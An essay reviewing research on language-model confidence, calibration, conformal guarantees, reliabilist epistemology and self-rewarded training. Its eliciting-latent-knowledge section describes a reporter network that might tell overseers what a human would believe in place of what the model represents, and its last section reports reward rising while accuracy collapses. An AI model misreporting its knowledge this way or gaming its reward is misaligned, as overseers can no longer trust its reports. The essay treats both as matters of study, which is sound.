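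In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested stated penalties for wrong answers on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored worse than the zero they would have got by never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%, so grading on accuracy alone would discourage it. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

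### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model can abstain often without following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, though it should have raised it. Abstention had little room to increase, but it also fell without the instruction, by 5.5 points.

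In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the larger Gemma 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower and when the stated threshold was higher. But it gave its confidence too little weight, so one extra point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

Training can make a model more responsive to a confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, attribute an earlier failure to a common algorithm that rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. If a group contains right and wrong answers but no abstentions, the rescaled rewards are the same whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model can't learn from the penalty's size. The researchers removed this rescaling and trained a model with 4 billion parameters. As the target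 rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the highest target.

### Confidence from a probe

A probe can compute a confidence score from a model's activations, so the model doesn't have to state one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from articles in its prompt. When the model stated a confidence above 50%, it was overconfident. Forecasts it gave 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. A probe trained to predict whether a forecast would be right had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence.

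The two scores ranked the forecasts about equally well (0.756 against 0.758 AUROC), so the probe did not contain more information about which forecasts were right. Sarfati and colleagues had fitted the probe to known outcomes but had not adjusted the stated confidence. Fitting the stated confidence to the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap, just as a fitted threshold corrected Villuri and colleagues' YES/NO answers. A separate experiment on mathematics included such a correction. For a model trained to be calibrated, corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but for the original model, the probe had a much lower ECE than the best corrected alternative (0.083 against 0.270).

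The forecasting probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from new sources, but its own calibration worsened. Its ECE was 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, against 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, against 0.178. The Al Jazeera figure is about three times the probe's ECE of 0.044 on the original test, and is also higher than the ECE of stated confidence on that test.

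### When the error rate changes

An error detector can lose its calibration when the proportion of responses containing errors changes, even if responses with and without errors each look the same as before. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a set of responses, 35% of which contain an error, and it assigns a new response a 50% chance of containing one. The evidence in that response must have raised the odds of an error from 35:65 to 1:1, a factor of 1.86. If only 10% of responses contain errors, the same evidence raises the odds from 10:90 to about 0.21:1, a probability of 17%, but the detector will still output 50%.

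In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had one language model read source passages, a question and a response written by another model. A linear probe on the reading model's activations estimated the probability that the response contained something the passages didn't support. On a test set where 34.9% of responses had unsupported content, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.073 and 0.088, depending on the reading model. For individual task types, it was as high as 0.121.

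The probe's F1 score at a cut-off of 50% was 0.76 on the whole test set but only about 0.40 on responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, about 10% of which had unsupported content. Part of this drop comes from the lower share of bad responses. A detector that catches 75% of bad responses and wrongly flags 13% of good ones has an F1 of 0.75 when 35% of responses are bad, but 0.51 when 10% are. The probe still ranked the two GPT models' responses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, so a new cut-off would help. Choosing one requires checked responses from the new setting, or at least a good estimate of how often responses there are bad.

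### Agreement between samples

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times. If the model has no particular answer, its samples should vary. But counting different strings overstates the variation, because "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures variation in meaning instead.

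Suppose the question is where a little-known poet was born. A program samples ten answers, and a language model checks each pair to see whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into one group. The result might be six for Lyon, three for Paris and one for Nice. The semantic entropy is then

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

The entropy would have been zero if all ten answers had meant Lyon, however they were worded. Treating ten different wordings as ten different answers would have given 3.32 bits. The method requires no labelled answers, but Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer.

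Measuring the entropy of repeated answers works well for the arbitrary errors that Kalai and Vempala's bound describes. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, the highest possible entropy for three answers. The method is much less useful when a model repeats the same mistakes. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, but with only two groups of answers the entropy can't exceed 1 bit. If a model has learned a false fact thoroughly, like Slocum and colleagues' baking temperature of 450°F, it may give the same wrong answer every time and have an entropy of zero. Training a model to agree with itself could also lower its entropy without making it more accurate.

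Agreement between samples also depends on the sampling settings. Sarfati and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how readily the sampling program picks less likely tokens. As they raised it to about 1.6, the share of Eternis-Forecaster's answers in the most common group fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at around 37%. A cut-off for semantic entropy chosen at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another.

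### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

A model may be uncertain because the outcome is random or because it lacks information. Researchers call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A model could assign a 50% chance to heads for either reason. If the coin is fair, nothing the model could learn beforehand would help it predict the next toss. But if the coin has either two heads or two tails, the model could predict every later toss after seeing one.

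One can separate the two by averaging over the possibilities the model hasn't ruled out:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them.

For the fair coin, the only possibility gives heads a 50% chance, so the full 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. For the trick coin, heads is certain under one possibility and tails is certain under the other. Each prediction has zero entropy, so the full 1 bit comes from their disagreement and is epistemic. The average prediction is 50% for both coins, so the stated probability doesn't distinguish them.

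Sampling repeatedly from a single model doesn't separate them either. If the question is "Name a city in France", semantic entropy will be high although every answer is right. Researchers sometimes train several networks and measure how much they disagree. That can reveal gaps that the networks fill differently, but networks trained on the same text may also make the same mistake.

Looking up someone's birthday will resolve uncertainty about it, but looking up more facts about a fair coin won't help predict the next toss. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated at 50% in either case, so calibration doesn't show whether it is worth gathering more evidence.

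### A guarantee from exchangeability

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, provides a guarantee even if the model's confidence is not calibrated. It requires the checked cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from the same population satisfy this requirement.

Suppose we have checked 99 cases and given each a score, where a higher score is worse. We will soon have one new case. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest (ignoring ties). There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 lowest. Whenever it is, it is no higher than the 90th lowest of the 99 scores we already have. We can thus use that score as a limit and know that the new one will stay within it with 90% probability. In general,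 with n checked cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the limit is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The chance that the new score stays within it is

k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to factual claims. Suppose a model has written 99 short biographies and given a confidence for every claim in them, and people have checked the claims. The score for each biography is the highest confidence the model gave to any false claim in it, or zero if every claim is true. Say the 90th lowest score is 0.83. When the model writes a new biography, a program deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.83 or less. With at least 90% probability, this removes all the false claims.

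Poor confidence scores don't invalidate this guarantee, but they make it less useful. If the confidences were random, the limit would be high and the program would delete nearly every claim. If ten of the 99 biographies contained a false claim with 100% confidence, the limit would be 100% and the program would delete every claim. Consistent errors, which semantic entropy can miss, therefore make the program delete more content, provided the people checking the claims recognise them as errors.

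The 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 80% of the biographies are of famous people and 20% of obscure ones. The method could succeed on every famous person but only half the obscure ones and still meet the guarantee, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

If users then ask only about obscure people, the success rate drops to 50%. The proof no longer applies because the new cases tend to have higher scores than the checked ones, so they are no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The method's output would not show this drop. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to checked cases that resemble the new ones, but they have to know how the mix of cases has changed.

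Moon observed this kind of failure with a simpler method, which fitted a confidence threshold to checked answers without a conformal guarantee. Moon fitted the threshold on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range evenly from popular to obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. A threshold fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. A fitted threshold can therefore permit too many errors or withhold too many good answers, and a user in a new domain doesn't know which to expect.

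### Rates and particular answers

Calibration lets users estimate an error rate. If a company uses 10,000 answers that a model gave with 90% confidence, and thorough testing on similar answers found that about 90% were correct, it can expect about 1,000 errors. It can then decide whether that number is acceptable, or how many people to hire to look for the errors. But the confidence score doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

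Applying the rate to one answer is harder, because every answer belongs to many groups. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Of these answers, 750 are about well-known people, and 720 of those (96%) are right. The other 250 are about obscure people, and 180 of those (72%) are right. The model is calibrated at 90% overall, but someone who has asked about an obscure person should expect a 72% chance that the answer is right. Dividing the obscure people by century or country could change the rate again, but the groups eventually become too small to measure, and a single answer is either true or false.

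Someone who knows nothing else about an answer can reasonably bet on it at the overall rate of correct answers. But that is a reason for accepting the bet, and it would be just as good if the answer were wrong. It also stops applying once the person learns something that makes the answer unusual.

In a new domain, even a model's overall accuracy is unknown until someone checks a sample of its answers by other means. People can do this for birthdays and, once the outcomes are known, for news forecasts. Without independent checks, nobody can measure the calibration error, and the only support for a confidence of 90% is the model's record in other domains.

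## Whether predictive success can justify a model from within

When nobody can check a model's answers independently, people may still trust it because its predictions have been good so far. Whether that is a sound reason depends on what justifies a belief and on what the predictions had to match to count as good.

### Reliabilism

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that Alvin Goldman proposed the theory in 1979 after comparing the ways people come to believe things. We regard beliefs as justified when they come from vision, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to truths, but not when they come from wishful thinking or guesswork, which often lead to falsehoods. Beliefs reached by reasoning must also start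 from justified premises, because a valid argument can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion.

The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. A small child can be justified in believing that there is a dog in the garden without being able to give any reason to trust eyesight. By the same logic, someone who believes the answers of an accurate model could be justified even if nobody had tested the model.

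Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that anyone has such a power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, although a reliable process produced it. Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases by comparing the process with ones they already regard as reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles the unreliable ones. His suggestion may explain why we would criticise Norman, but it doesn't help Norman, or the user of an untested model, decide what to believe.

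### Which process counts

To say how reliable a process is, one has to specify the process. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the example of Smith, who looks out his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process he used can be described as perception, as vision, or as vision of a tree in good light, and each of these may have a different success rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem. A model's answer about an obscure person likewise belongs to several groups of answers with different error rates. A statistician can report all these rates, but a reliabilist has to say which one determines whether the belief is justified.

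Jack Lyons draws on psychology and identifies the process with the mental algorithms that produced the belief, together with conditions that affect them, such as lighting. For a neural network, this could make the process too narrow. With random sampling turned off, a network always computes the same answer from the same input. If the process is that exact computation, it is 100% reliable when the answer is true and 0% reliable when it is false, so an answer is justified exactly when it is true. Erik Olsson relies instead on the categories that ordinary people use, and experiments suggest that people largely agree on them. But an ordinary category such as "asking a chatbot" is too broad to separate questions about famous people from questions about obscure ones.

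Goldman replied that we can know a process is reliable without being able to define it. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without knowing how she grips the ball. That seems right for more shots of the same kind, but we can't infer from her record that she would be reliable from the far end of the court. We face the same problem when we apply a well-tested model in a new domain.

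### Reliabilism for computers

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, whose calculations have too many steps for any person to check. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources: verification and validation (for example, comparing results with measurements), robustness tests, the past successes and failures of the methods, and expert knowledge.

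*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that predictive accuracy is not enough. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It had an AUROC of 0.954. AUROC measures ranking, though Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain its original success.

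Durán denies that anyone could be justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no information about either. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the positions of planets well but was wrong about how they move. Durán adds that it is circular to justify the network's outputs by the functions that computed them. This charge seems misplaced, because Wu and Zhang compared the outputs with labels that the network had not produced, so the network could have failed the test. But the test checked only whether the network could tell two collections of photographs apart, and the collections may have differed in ways unrelated to crime.

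A system can also be reliable only in some places. Durán (2025), in the preprint of *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated how much. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the general approach but argue that reliability belongs to the person and the computer together. Suppose a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's limits will treat this as a good guess, while a new user may be certain there is a door. The same output then leads to a reliable process in the developer and an unreliable one in the new user. Schmidt and Blatt also object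 that the theory sets no threshold for reliability, which they think should depend on the moral stakes. Durán's 2026 chapter partly addresses the point about people by applying "reliable" to a whole system, including its social setting, but it leaves the threshold at "most of the time".

Schmidt and Blatt add that a user who wants to act responsibly needs reasons to think the system is reliable, even if it is. Durán and Formanek had already required such reasons, which makes their theory more demanding than Goldman's. Most users can't assess the evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would have them rely on independent certification.

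Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that a few egregious errors can undermine trust in a system even if they barely change its error rate. A program might read 9,999 X-rays correctly and then report a broken wrist in a picture of a teapot. Its error rate would be 0.01%, but the mistake would suggest that it wasn't recognising wrists in the way its users assumed. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends the theory against this objection, and his 2026 chapter accepts occasional errors so long as they do not persist. That reply may be enough for someone who needs only an error rate, but when the question is whether the program has a world-model, one absurd error may be more informative than thousands of correct answers.

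All this evidence comes from cases that somebody has already checked. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that measuring accuracy requires the true answers, which are unavailable when a decision has to be made.

Other evidence still matters when a system has an excellent record. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) objects to the argument that people should replace their own judgement with that of any system that reliably does better, because a compromise would lower accuracy. The system may not have considered everything the person knows. For example, a doctor may know about an operation that is missing from the patient's file. Lange thinks people should defer by default, but not when the question lies outside the system's tested domain, when the system shows recurring errors, when a comparably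 reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system probably didn't consider. People could not detect any of these conditions from the system's answer alone.

### A thermometer that checks itself

Could a system supply the missing evidence by testing itself? Suppose the owner of a thermometer tests its accuracy as follows.

1. The owner sees that the thermometer reads 21°C.
2. The owner trusts the thermometer and concludes that it is 21°C.
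3. The owner deduces that the thermometer was right this time.
4. After 1,000 such days, the owner concludes that the thermometer is reliable.

The thermometer has a perfect record, but both sound and broken thermometers always pass this test. If the owner initially gave it a 50% chance of being sound, the probability should still be 50%. Comparing it with a second, trusted thermometer can change this probability. Suppose a sound thermometer would agree with the trusted one 95% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time, independently on each occasion. Ten agreements in a row would multiply the odds that the thermometer is sound by (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 613, and raise the probability to 99.8%.

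Jonathan Vogel used a similar case against reliabilism in 2000, about a driver called Roxanne who trusts her fuel gauge. If her gauge, or the thermometer, happens to be accurate, then looking at it, trusting it, deducing and generalising are all reliable processes, so reliabilism seems to imply that the conclusion is justified. Vogel found this absurd. The procedure is called bootstrapping, and it is an example of epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has a reason to think the source is reliable.

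Philosophers disagree about where the procedure goes wrong.

| Diagnosis | Step that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No source deserves trust without prior evidence that it is reliable | 2 | The owner had no reason to trust the reading |
| A test must be able to count against the thing it tests | 4 | No reading could have counted as an error, so there is nothing to generalise from |
| A conclusion drawn from the readings can't serve as new evidence about them | The use of step 2 in steps 3 and 4 | The owner got the temperatures from the thermometer |
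| Circular support is real if the source is reliable | None, if the thermometer is accurate | A person who doubts the thermometer still gets no help |

Rejecting step 2 is the simplest solution, but James van Cleve argued in 2003 that theories that reject it lead to widespread scepticism. If we needed evidence that our eyes were reliable before we could trust them, we would have to get it from touch, memory or reasoning, and we would need evidence for those too.

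Hilary Kornblith, Michael Titelbaum and others have therefore suggested that the problem is "no lose investigations", which could never count against the hypothesis. On this view, the owner may be entitled to believe that it is 21°C, but not to treat 1,000 such beliefs as test results.

Jonathan Weisberg traces the problem to how support passes from one belief to the next, a fault he calls "epistemic feedback". The readings alone leave the probability that the thermometer is sound at 50%. If the owner also knew that the actual temperature had matched every reading, the probability would be close to 100%. But the owner only inferred the temperatures from the readings, and an inference can't add information that its premises lacked.

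William Alston accepted that a circular argument can justify belief in a source, provided that the source is in fact reliable. He also recognised that a crystal-ball gazer could build up an equally impressive record by consulting the ball about its own successes. Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and a record of this kind can't help them do that.

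### Predictions that observations can contradict

Testing a model by its own predictions need not be circular. Suppose a weather model forecasts 21°C for noon tomorrow. If the forecast is compared with a thermometer reading at noon, it may turn out to be wrong, so a long run of successes is evidence for the model. This is true even if the model itself scores the predictions. But if the forecast is compared only with another of the model's own estimates, with no new measurement, the comparison can show at most whether the model is consistent.

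Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, recommend that self-driving cars check their model of the road against observations. The model would predict what the car's sensors are about to detect, and the car would adjust the model to reduce its errors. The errors would give continuous feedback on the model's accuracy, and a large error, such as failing to predict an obstruction, would trigger slower reasoning or a switch to another model.

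Consistency checks can expose some errors, but not a constant one, such as that of a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. Agreement between a model's answers is evidence that they are true only if someone has tested the model on questions with known answers and found that its answers agree more often when they are right. Even then, rewarding a model for agreement can make its answers agree more while their accuracy collapses.

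Pretraining tests a language model's predictions against the actual next word in a document. Good results are evidence that the model will predict similar documents well. But when the model writes its own answer, nothing outside it can contradict its predictions until someone checks the answer, a program runs or new information arrives.

### Judging a mind with the mind it has

Outside observations don't fully remove circularity, because someone has to interpret them using senses and reasoning that nobody has proved reliable from scratch. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If every proportion of red was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, seven of the remaining eleven are red,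 so the chance is 7/11. The same observations support opposite bets, depending on the starting assumption.

Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect something to become less likely the more often it has happened. When asked why they keep a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which to them is a good reason to expect it to work next time.

Most of us expect the future to resemble the past, and our only justification is that this has worked so far. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular. He replies that we can examine our reasoning only by using the reasoning we have now, but that examining it is still very different from declaring it beyond question. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and also lists the mass of a helium atom as 20 grams. The sheet's support for itself is circular too, but nothing connects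 the writing with helium atoms, so it could be right only by coincidence. Human brains do have a connection to their surroundings, because natural selection would have eliminated animals whose expectations about those surroundings kept failing.

Yudkowsky relies on common sense to distinguish a reflective loop from a vicious circle. The thermometer example suggests a more definite test, which is whether anything in the loop could have failed. This test rules out the sheet of paper but not the minds in Yudkowsky's example, whose predictions fail constantly and who treat each failure as encouragement. So a loop must be able to fail, and whoever is in it must also treat failure as a reason to change. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument could persuade a mind that shared none of our standards.

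Training a network is somewhat like natural selection, since the training program adjusted the network's weights whenever it predicted text badly. This is a reason to trust the network's representation of the world where a mistake in it would have led to bad predictions of text, but not where writers share a mistake or in situations unlike any that the text describes.

### The map and the territory

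*The Useful Idea of Truth*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes the reality outside the loop. In his account, beliefs determine what a person predicts, and reality determines what happens. He imagines an AI that has stored the belief that it is daytime and so predicts that its sensor will detect blue through the window. But somebody has shipped the computer to another continent, and the sensor detects the night sky. To make sense of this, the AI needs to distinguish its belief from the sky and recognise that rewriting the belief would not change what the sensor detects.

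Beliefs can also support each other without being connected to any observation. In Yudkowsky's example, students learn that an author is "post-utopian" because her work shows "colonial alienation", and that colonial alienation is typical of post-utopians. They can pass an exam on this without learning anything about what to expect from her books.

*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* gives a pragmatist criticism of the picture of beliefs as a map and reality as the territory. It argues that we can compare beliefs only with experience, not directly with reality. It concludes that we should call beliefs true to the extent that they predict experience, and drop the assumption that something further lies behind experience. The "territory" would then be experience itself.

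Two examples support the realist side. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky describes a photon so far away that, because the universe is expanding, no trace of it could return to us. It seems true that the photon still exists, although none of our experiences depend on it. A critic in the comments on the pragmatist essay imagines creatures living in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells that are either on or off. There is a complete list of which cells are on, even if no creature in that world could write it down. The essay's author replies that only someone outside the simulation could have such a list, and that nobody is outside our universe.

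The critic has the stronger argument, because each cell is on or off even if the creatures can't write the list. But the pragmatist is right that nobody could use an inaccessible fact to test a model. Both sides agree that experience can contradict a prediction, so neither has to accept the thermometer's record. Their disagreement matters in practice when a model's only "experience" is one sensor's output.

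### Predicting a camera and knowing about a diamond

Paul Christiano and colleagues described a problem of this kind in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a network predicts the camera's video. A thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. A good network correctly predicts that the video will still show a diamond. It may also represent the theft, because keeping track of the thief helps it predict the video. But we can't tell from its accurate predictions whether it represents the diamond, the photograph or only the image.

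The owner could train a second network, a "reporter", to determine from the predictor's activations whether the diamond is there, using cases where people know the answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond, or it might learn to output what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the right answer in every case that people label correctly. They give different answers when the video would fool a person, but people can't label those cases correctly.

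A probe trained on statements people can check has the same weakness. This problem differs from that of worlds that produce identical observations, where the data can't settle which world is real. Here the predictor may contain the answer, but its owner doesn't know how to get it out.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a partial solution. He says the difficulty is that we train a model on examples of the things we later ask about, and we have no examples of causes that nobody observes. He would therefore describe the causes in ordinary language and mark every statement in the training data as either a fact or something that somebody wrote. Only statements that are certain, such as proved theorems, would be marked as facts. The model could then learn to explain why a person wrote a sentence, with the truth of the sentence as one possible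 explanation. People could then ask about unobserved causes in the format reserved for facts.

The model would answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, its confident answers would be trustworthy, although it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. For uncertain events, people could ask whether the probability of harm lies within a certain range, a claim that is either true or false. An operator could then block any action unless the model was confident that the probability of harm was low enough.

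This guarantee holds only in the limit, and it assumes that the format for facts keeps its meaning when the model applies it to things nobody has observed. All the examples in that format would be ones people had got right, so they would not show the model what to output in cases where people would be confidently wrong. Bengio can't completely rule out that the format's meaning would drift. He suggests testing for this by comparing the model's usage with an ordinary language model's, but this test would miss any mistake the two models shared.

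### Passing an answer through a tool

Software for AI agents often has one model query another. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this can make a poorly supported claim look like an observation. Suppose an agent queries a "risk expert" tool about a task, and the tool, which is another language model, returns "High risk". The software stores this output in the same form as a sensor reading or a database record, and the agent then reasons from it as if it were an observation.

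Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a step adds support to a claim only if it brings in new observations or a new, validated rule of inference, so moving a claim across a software interface adds none. They distinguish tools that observe the world, tools that compute something from observations, and tools that generate claims, and they do not count generated claims as observations. Their main theorem concerns software that treats models' claims and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated claims affect which other claims it accepts. They argue that such software cannot avoid circular justification, however good the models are. This conclusion is close to the assumptions, so the argument is useful mostly for identifying a common design that satisfies them.

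The claim that no improvement in the second model could help is too strong. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true. On questions with known answers, a second model has endorsed 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the first model's. Its endorsement raises the odds from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%. If the second model is instead a copy that would endorse the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 60%. The interface adds no support in either case. In the first, the support comes from the earlier test against known answers and the independence of the errors. A tool that looks up records does not guarantee support either, since a database may contain text that a language model wrote.

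### Where the positions part

Suppose the diamond is still in the vault, and the owner believes this because the reporter says so. According to Goldman's theory, the belief is justified if this way of forming beliefs is in fact reliable, even if nobody has ever inspected the camera. Durán and Formanek would also require reasons to think it reliable, such as a series of past inspections that confirmed the reports. Romanchuk and Bondar would classify the report as a generated claim, not an observation, even with those past inspections.

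Yudkowsky and the pragmatist differ about what the owner's belief means. Yudkowsky holds that it is true because the diamond is there, whatever anyone experiences, while the pragmatist holds that it is true to the extent that it predicts experience, including both what appears on the screen and what the owner would see and feel on opening the vault. Both can therefore explain why a network that predicts only the video might still be wrong about the diamond. On either view, more correct predictions of the video would not help distinguish the diamond from a photograph that looks the same to the camera.

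## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence

Testing a thermometer against its own readings reveals nothing about its accuracy, but does it no harm. Some researchers have a language model judge its own answers, then train it on those judgements, which changes the model. If they know the correct answers but keep them out of the training, they can measure how well the model's confidence substitutes for outside evidence.

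### Two kinds of intrinsic reward

In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from a model, gives each a score called a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Known solutions are expensive, and they become harder to get as models approach expert level. An intrinsic reward doesn't need them, because it uses only the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides such rewards into two families.

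Certainty rewards measure how probable the model finds its own text. One version averages the log-probability of every token in an answer y to a question x:

r(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16, and one with 0.5 and 0.4 scores −0.80.

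The other family rewards agreement between samples. With majority voting,

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common final answer among N samples, and 0 otherwise.

If five of eight samples answer "12" and three answer "15", the five get the reward, even if the right answer is 15.

### How training sharpens a preference

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, the aim is then to maximise

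Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of each answer before and after the update, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The update therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises.

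Suppose β is 1 and the most common answer is wrong. Majority voting multiplies that answer's probability by e, about 2.72, and the others' by 1. After the first update, Z is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.4 + 0.1, or 1.86.

| Answer | At the start | After one update | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, most common | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Right | 40% | 22% | 10% |
| Another wrong answer | 10% | 5% | 2% |

If the right answer had started at 50% and the wrong one at 40%, the right answer would have reached 88%. A real training step moves the probabilities only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the initial majority answer's probability approaches 100% if it stays the majority answer and each step makes it more likely.

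If training only taught a model to give its original majority answers, its single answers could become at most about as accurate as those majority answers. In one experiment, they exceeded this limit. On 30 competition problems, the majority answer among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 51% of the time. After majority-vote training on the same problems, the model's single answers were right 68% of the time. The majority answer had probably changed from wrong to right on some problems, because training on one problem changes the weights the model uses for all of them.

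### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or outperformed the same model trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Researchers compared majority voting with four certainty rewards and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

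The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers (ten tokens at 0.9 give 0.35, two give 0.81), and the model's answers became too brief. Two rewards based on entropy led the model to repeat predictable text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with "self-certainty", which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. He et al. call collapse inevitable, but the model did not collapse in their tests when they added a penalty to self-certainty. It improved little, however.

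Taking more samples per question made training collapse sooner. Runs collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while those with eight or fewer completed the full pass without collapsing. More samples identify the majority answer more reliably, but that only helps if the majority answer is right.

The starting model affected the outcome more than the settings did. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In a related Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout. A larger model was not necessarily more stable, since Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the 1.7B model.

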